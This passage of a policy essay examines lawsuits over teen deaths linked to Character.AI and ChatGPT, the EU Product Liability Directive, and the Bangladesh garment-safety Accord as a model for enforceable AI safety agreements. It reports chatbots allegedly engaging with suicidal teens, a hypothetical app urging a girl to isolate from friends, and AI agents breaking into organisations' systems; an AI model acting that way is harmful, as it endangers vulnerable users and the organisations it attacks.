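Garcia's lawyers obtained messages that her son had sent in the minutes before he died, but she could not read them. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the company had claimed them as confidential "trade secrets". It is hard to see what a competitor could have learned from them. She asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data.

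The Raines were in a better position because they had found the conversations on their son's phone before they sued. They could quote the conversations in their complaint and publish them without OpenAI's permission. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its instructions to ChatGPT about suicide and self-harm. They based this allegation partly on successive versions of guidelines that OpenAI had published.

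Little of the companies' internal correspondence has become public in either case. Garcia's testimony relies largely on chat messages and on podcast interviews in which co-founder Noam Shazeer talked about launching quickly. OpenAI filed its fuller set of Adam's transcripts under seal, which protects his privacy but prevents outsiders from checking the company's account of them.

Discovery can also be painful for a family. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial service. A company that disputes the cause of a death may have legitimate questions for people who knew the child, but some parents would drop a case rather than have those people questioned.

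### Lawsuits and safety changes

Both companies changed their products while the cases were under way.

| Date | Lawsuits and official action | Safety changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces new measures, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces features for teenagers |
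| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's case proceed | |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children; the Raines sue | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| September 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry into companion chatbots; Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces a system to estimate users' ages and launches parental controls |
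| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with five families | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from its consumer app |

The timing suggests that the companies were responding to pressure. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. But a company cannot design such features in a day, so measures announced on the day of a lawsuit must already have been in preparation. The lawsuit may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to build them.

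By autumn 2025, the companies also faced a Senate hearing, a federal inquiry, proposed laws and constant press coverage. Character.AI's announcement about under-18s cited news reports and questions from regulators, not the lawsuits. The deaths may also have persuaded some employees that the products were unsafe.

These pressures were linked to the lawsuits, however. CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* reports that Delaware and several other states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's suit. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) says that the high-profile suits prompted California politicians to pass new chatbot laws. The evidence suggests that the lawsuits contributed to the changes, partly by drawing in regulators and legislators. Internal emails might show how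 much the suits contributed, but the families who settled can no longer use a trial to make those emails public.

One of those California laws, SB 243, lets other families sue. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. Someone injured by a violation can seek a court order and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Two weeks earlier, California had adopted SB 53, which leaves penalties for frontier developers' safety breaches to the attorney general. Lawmakers may have found it easier to let individuals sue under the chatbot law because they could see who the victims were.

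### The price of confidentiality

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google settled Garcia's suit and four others. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). In a joint statement with the families' law firm, Character.AI said it had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. Garcia had asked the court for safety measures as well as money, but outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement includes such measures.

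A family can have good reasons to accept such terms. It receives compensation without the risk of losing at trial, and nobody cross-examines the parents in public or reads their child's private messages aloud. But the next family may have to gather the same evidence.

A developer that expects more lawsuits will pay extra to keep the evidence secret. Suppose it faces 20 further claims of $5 million each, and publishing the evidence from the first case would raise each claimant's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Secrecy then saves the developer an expected $10 million, twice the value of a single claim. It can offer the first family more than a jury would award and still save money, but the other 20 claimants lose access to evidence that would have helped them.

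Specialised law firms reduce this problem somewhat. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented all five families and has helped bring seven suits against OpenAI, so it can reuse its experience even where it cannot reuse documents. Legislators can do more. A 1990 Florida law voids agreements to the extent that they conceal a "public hazard", and lets people who are substantially affected, including journalists, challenge them. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a chatbot's design as such a hazard, and a federal court might not apply the state law at all. But the law is an example of a disclosure right for people who are not parties to the lawsuit.

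### When the developer runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It attributed its failure to legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff, and said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. CNA still described the five families' settlements, announced in January, as "preliminary".

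In December, the company agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to license technology to Disney for $20 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that both deals needed a judge's approval. Together they would bring in about as much as the company had been losing every five months. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyers would then generally not have to compensate people the app had already injured, who would have to seek payment from what remained of the old company, alongside its other creditors.

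Garcia had a second defendant that could pay. A family that sued only Character.AI might win but receive just a fraction of the award.

A group of 40 state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge to protect children's chat histories, and the winning bidder for the app will not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general still had concerns, and on 3 December they asked the judge to delay the hearing on the sales by a week (Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

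### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software as a product, which settles one of the questions in Garcia's case. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a substantial update to an older product can bring it under the new rules. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

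The dispute about speech could also arise under the directive, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, the CJEU held that a bad health tip did not make the newspaper that printed it defective. The tip had led a reader to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is information too. The injured person would do better to base the claim on the software, for example its missing age checks, as Garcia did.

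European courts generally give claimants less access to the other side's documents than American discovery does. Article 9 narrows that difference. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product is defective, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

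Suppose a 15-year-old in Vienna develops severe depression after months of using a companion app launched in 2027. Her claim is worth €200,000.

1. Her parents give the court her chats, in which the app urged her to stop seeing friends, and a psychiatrist's report. These make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to hand over its tests of the app on teenagers and any alerts that her account triggered. It refuses a request for other users' conversations as disproportionate.
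3. The company produces a two-page summary and withholds the tests.
4. The court presumes that the app is defective. The company fails to rebut this.
5. The family still has to prove the girl's illness and that the defect caused it.

If the family had a 30% chance of proving the defect without the documents and a 60% chance of proving causation, its chance of winning was 18%, and the claim was worth €36,000 on average. The presumption raises the chance to 60% and the value to €120,000, so withholding the tests costs the company €84,000 on average.

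The presumption might not be enough to make the company disclose its tests. It applies only to the case in which the company withheld evidence, so if the tests would help a thousand other families, the company may prefer to lose that case. The presumption therefore puts less pressure on a company with many potential claimants than on one with few.

Article 10 can also help claimants prove causation. If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. If a case is so technically complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. That could matter a good deal with AI models, because even their developers often cannot explain their behaviour.

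The directive works through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

### Objections from industry

Business groups argued during the negotiations that the new rules would encourage speculative lawsuits and expose trade secrets. The plausibility requirement and the court's power to protect confidential documents address much of this concern. Someone who suspects an app but has no evidence cannot use Article 9 to search the company's files. The directive does not define "plausibility", so whether courts ask for too little evidence or too much will depend on how they interpret it.

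JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who raises a broader objection to liability without fault. He argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh its full consequences, and that it could discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard to see. A court hears from the person a chatbot harmed but not from the thousands of lonely people it might have comforted. However, neither the American claims nor the directive makes a developer pay for every injury. The claimant has to establish a defect, if necessary with the help of a presumption, and a court can consider whether the developer could have prevented the harm without losing the benefits, for example with an age check, which would take little away from a lonely adult.

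Under the directive, a manufacturer can also escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. The defence is less likely to help AI developers with dangers to teenagers, because the American cases have made those dangers widely known.

Industry had more success against a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022. It would have let people ask a court for evidence about a high-risk AI system before suing, if the company had refused to provide it. It would also have covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include discrimination. Critics said it added to rules that companies already had to follow under the AI Act and the new product liability law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw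 no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The two laws would have overlapped on physical injuries but little else. A rejected job applicant has suffered no injury that the Product Liability Directive covers, and a company such as Hugging Face cannot use the directive because only individuals can claim. The withdrawn proposal might have helped both obtain evidence if a high-risk system was involved.

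### Claims that begin with an injury

The Product Liability Directive gives a right to evidence only to people claiming compensation for damage that has already happened, so a parent who thinks a chatbot is dangerous cannot use it to check before harm occurs. A court that finds a defect awards money rather than ordering the company to fix the product. The prospect of paying may make developers more careful, but it does not let the people at risk check whether developers have taken care.

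State authorities can act earlier, because consumer protection laws often let them sue over unlawful practices without proving that a particular person was injured. Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Private claimants in America can ask for more than money. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, sued OpenAI that October. They want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they succeed, the order would protect other children much as an audit right would, but the parents could ask for it only after their son had died.

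## Bangladesh garment factories under a binding accord and a company-run alliance

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers, according to Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. The foreign brands and retailers that bought clothes from Bangladeshi factories then set up two safety programmes. Companies ran one of them, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Garment workers' unions could enforce the other, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), against the brands before an accident happened, whereas parents who sue a chatbot company usually do so after their child has come to harm. The two programmes inspected factories in the same industry over roughly the same five years, which allows an unusually close comparison.

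Bangladesh already had fire and building laws, but *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) describes weak enforcement. Officials announced factory visits in advance and had up to three years to revisit a factory with violations. The duties that factories owed to the state had therefore done little for the workers.

### How the Accord worked

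Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord in May 2013. Eight Bangladeshi unions and 40 brands also signed at the start, and the number of brands rose to 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The system had several steps:

1. Unions and brands each chose up to three members of a steering committee, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair.
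2. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for a brand, union or factory. It could not interfere with inspections or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
3. Within two weeks of an inspection, the inspector sent a report to the factory's managers and safety committee, any union representatives there, the brands and the steering committee. The public could read it within six weeks.
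4. Brands had to make the factory carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. They also had to make it keep paying its workers for up to six months if it closed for the work.
5. Brands had to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable for their main suppliers, or help in another way, such as with loans.
6. If a factory refused to take part, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
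7. Workers could report dangers to the inspector in confidence.
8. If a union thought a brand had broken the agreement, it could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The Accord resembles the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, since unions had a seat in its governance, received the inspection reports and could bring a case. But the unions' powers came from a contract, so only signatories could use them. A machinist could report a blocked fire exit, but she needed a signatory union to take the brand to arbitration.

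Each brand contributed up to $500,000 a year to a common budget that paid for the inspections, so the inspector's income did not depend on pleasing any one factory or brand. The reform of pollution audits in Gujarat removed the same conflict of interest.

### How the Alliance differed

Boudreau reports that several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because it involved unions and subjected buyers to binding arbitration. Soon afterwards they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its 29 members, including Walmart, Gap and Target, together accounted for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh. The Alliance's *Members Agreement* set out its rules.

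| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the rules | Unions and brands have equal votes on the steering committee | A board oversees the programme, and companies can amend the agreement by a two-thirds vote |
| Inspections | Staff working under an independent inspector | Approved inspectors, whom each company chooses from a list |
| What the public can read | Each factory's inspection report and repair plan | A monthly list of factories, the problems found and progress on repairs |
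| Help with the cost of repairs | Brands must make repairs affordable for their main suppliers | Companies may offer loans |
| Workers' complaints | Confidential reports to the inspector | An anonymous hotline or similar service |
| Action against a company that breaks the rules | Arbitration brought by a union or another signatory | The Alliance's internal procedures |

Alliance members did take on binding financial obligations. A company that imported between $100 million and $250 million of clothing a year from Bangladesh owed $675,000 annually. If it left after 18 months, having paid for two years, it still owed the remaining three years' fees, about $2 million. After two years, it could leave by paying one extra year's fee. A company that stopped buying from Bangladesh altogether paid no exit fee.

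The members' safety promises were much weaker. The agreement stated that the companies intended "no rights be created in any third parties", so workers could not sue under it the way a life insurance beneficiary can sue under a policy. Members also gave up any claims against each other arising from the agreement. Under its terms, a member that ignored a dangerous factory would at most face the Alliance's internal procedures.

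From the start, the Accord required brands to make factories respect workers' right to refuse work they reasonably believed was unsafe. The Alliance added a similar requirement in April 2014, but only for imminent and serious danger to a worker's life (Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, *Members Agreement Amendment 1*, 2014).

### Two brands taken to arbitration

IndustriALL and UNI started arbitration against one fashion brand in July 2016 and another in October. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time or negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. They asked the tribunal to order the brands to set aside money for repairs and give workers hazard pay. The brands denied breaking the agreement.

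The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) records how the dispute went to arbitration although the steering committee had not agreed on either case. In the second case, the three union representatives thought the complaint had merit and the three brand representatives did not. The brands then argued that arbitration could not begin because the committee had never reached a decision to appeal. The tribunal rejected this argument in September 2017. Had it agreed, the brands' representatives could have blocked any claim by voting together.

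The brands also said that the arbitration clause might be too flawed to work, but they agreed to let the tribunal hear these two disputes. A less cooperative company might have spent years contesting the clause. The next version of the Accord specified that the Permanent Court of Arbitration would administer disputes in The Hague.

Both cases settled before any ruling on whether the brands had broken the agreement. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, with a hearing due in March. Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, reports that the second settlement came eight days after the unions filed their reply.

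The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work on pay and conditions (IndustriALL (2018)). The repair money averaged at most about $13,000 per factory, so the suppliers may still have had to pay for much of the work. The first settlement also provided money for repairs.

The unions waited 17 months for the first settlement and 15 for the second. Covington represented them free of charge, which a smaller union could not count on. The tribunal also kept the brands' names confidential, so shoppers could not tell which companies the unions had accused.

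The number of cases doesn't show how much the arbitration clause mattered, because other brands may have met their obligations to avoid arbitration. UNI's Christy Hoffman credits the Accord's binding nature with the repair of "tens-of-thousands of potentially deadly hazards" (IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018)). She led one of the unions that brought the cases, and her figure doesn't show how many of those hazards the brands would have dealt with without a binding agreement.

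### Coverage and repairs

The Accord covered more than 1,600 factories and two million workers when the arbitrations began. The Alliance covered 600 to 700 factories and about 1.2 million workers.

By the end of 2018, Alliance factories had completed 93% of their required repairs, including 90% of those most critical to safety, and 428 factories had finished all the main repairs in their original plans (The Financial Express, *93pc remediation of Alliance units done*, 2018). Just over three years into the programme, factories had completed only 55% of the high-priority repairs. The Alliance had told them to finish those repairs by July 2018 or face suspension (The Daily Star, *63pc repair works complete in Alliance factories*).

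This is strong evidence that a company-run programme can get dangerous buildings repaired. But the 93% appears to cover only factories still in the programme, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories over its lifetime. Suspending a factory with many unfinished repairs would raise the average without making its workers safer, since the factory could keep operating for other customers.

Both programmes could put pressure on factories by threatening to take away their orders, and the Alliance's success shows that this could work without the unions' claim. Under the Accord, the claim also let outsiders put pressure on the brands, which the Alliance did not allow. This mattered most when safety would cost a brand money or mean losing a cheap supplier.

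### What researchers measured

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to estimate how much workers' conditions improved after Rana Plaza. They compared the change in garment workers' conditions with the change for other workers, and compared that difference between the districts with most of the export factories and other districts. This removes the effect of trends shared by all workers in a district or by all garment workers in the country.

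Bossavie and colleagues estimated that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, and that wages rose by about 10%. Their 2020 working paper used a different comparison group, a combination of other industries with similar earlier trends to the garment industry. It estimated that conditions improved by only 0.45 standard deviations and that women's wages were 25% lower in 2016 than they would otherwise have been. The improvement in conditions is therefore much better supported than the rise in wages. Both versions measured the combined effect of everything that changed after the collapse, including a higher minimum wage.

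In *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (2023), Grier, Mahmood and Powell estimated that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would have had otherwise. In a 2020 paper, Bossavie and colleagues saw no noticeable fall in total garment employment. Both findings can be true if the industry would have grown much faster without the reforms, but that is hard to verify. Western governments also withdrew trade benefits from Bangladesh after the disaster, which could have reduced employment even without any safety programme.

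Boudreau ran a randomised trial inside the Alliance. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers, but few complied. In 2017 and 2018, the Alliance trained committee members at 41 randomly chosen factories and monitored those factories closely for six months, while another 43 had to wait for the same program. The Alliance helped fund the study but had no right to review or veto the paper before its release.

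| Outcome after about five months | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the law on safety committees | Rose by 0.22 standard deviations |
| Physical safety and awareness of it | Rose by 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic | Fell by 15–16%, in the 62 factories with records |
| Injuries in the factory's official register | Rose slightly, mainly because of minor injuries |
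| Wages and employment | No evidence of harm |

The rise in registered injuries may reflect better reporting, since a stronger committee can make workers more willing to report an accident. Well-managed factories improved most, while badly managed ones did not improve and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Four to five months later, compliance was still better in the factories that had received the programme, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

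The trial shows that companies can enforce a safety rule on their suppliers when a factory that ignores it risks losing all 29 customers. Both groups of factories belonged to the Alliance, so the trial didn't test what difference the unions' claim under the Accord made.

None of these studies isolates the effect of enforceability, because brands chose which programme to join and the two programmes had different members, factories and inspection methods. The Alliance also operated beside a stricter rival, which may have pushed it to do more. The evidence supports inspections backed by the threat of lost orders, but the case for adding an enforceable claim depends mainly on the two settlements.

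### Who paid, who decided and who was left out

Factories paid for most of the repairs in both programmes, while buyers continued to press them for lower prices. Bossavie and colleagues (2020) report that some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the cost and others closed. The Accord required brands to make repairs affordable, but factory owners had not signed it, so they had to rely on the unions to enforce that duty.

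Factory owners also had no vote on the Accord's steering committee. They and the government sat only on an advisory board, while foreign brands, unions and an inspector they appointed could decide whether a Bangladeshi factory kept its main customers. The government had a better claim than the brands to represent the public, but its own inspections had failed, and giving it control too soon could have put workers at risk again.

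The 2018 Accord tried to resolve this by providing for a handover to a national regulator once a joint committee of brands, unions, factory owners, the ILO and the government unanimously agreed that the regulator was ready. By 2023, the programme was working through the RSC, a local body, but the steering committee kept the power to withdraw its support (International Accord's *CSSP Bangladesh Agreement* (2023)).

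Many subcontractors remained outside both programmes. NYU Stern (2017) calculated that the two programmes covered 3.2 million of about 5.1 million workers in export factories, or 63%. Conditions were generally worse in the small subcontracting factories that larger suppliers hired to keep costs down. The Accord also applied to brands' subcontractors, but its inspectors could not visit a factory if a supplier had hired it without telling the brand.

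### What frontier AI has and lacks

IndustriALL and UNI already existed when Rana Plaza collapsed, and they could sustain a dispute for more than a year. Some people affected by AI have similar organisations, such as the union that backed the Uber drivers, but the future victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease have none. A consumer or civil liberties group could sign an agreement on their behalf, but the victims could not vote out its leaders.

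The Accord's inspectors could compare a factory's exits, wiring and columns with established safety standards. There is no comparable standard for how dangerous an AI model may be. An agreement with AI developers could therefore start with duties that are easier to check, such as running a promised test or telling an organisation that an AI agent has broken into its systems.

The Accord's approach to confidentiality would be easier to copy. The inspector published each factory's hazards but kept confidential which brands bought from it and how much. An AI agreement could list in advance what an evaluator must keep secret, such as a model's architecture, and let the evaluator publish the rest. METR's position at Anthropic is weaker because the company can redact any non-public information.

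Buyers of frontier AI also have less leverage than the brands had. A factory might have to close if it lost several large customers, so it had a strong reason to make repairs. Leading AI developers sell to many customers, and a bank that stopped using a model over safety concerns might fall behind its competitors. Large buyers such as governments could demand audits together, or developers could sign an agreement directly with affected groups. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so in this respect an AI agreement would be easier to organise than one with 220 brands.

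Persuading AI developers to sign a binding agreement would be harder. Unions and campaign groups had already drafted a safety agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse. Gap helped shape the text but would not sign it, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group. After the collapse, 40 brands accepted a binding agreement, while Gap and other companies formed the Alliance. AI developers responded to the break-ins of 2026 by signing the White House accord, which gives affected people no role. A legislature could avoid relying on developers' consent by giving suitable organisations the right to bring legal claims.

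A statutory claim could also last longer than a claim under the Accord, which expired on 31 May 2018. Nearly 200 brands signed its successor, but the unions could not enforce the new agreement against brands that did not sign.
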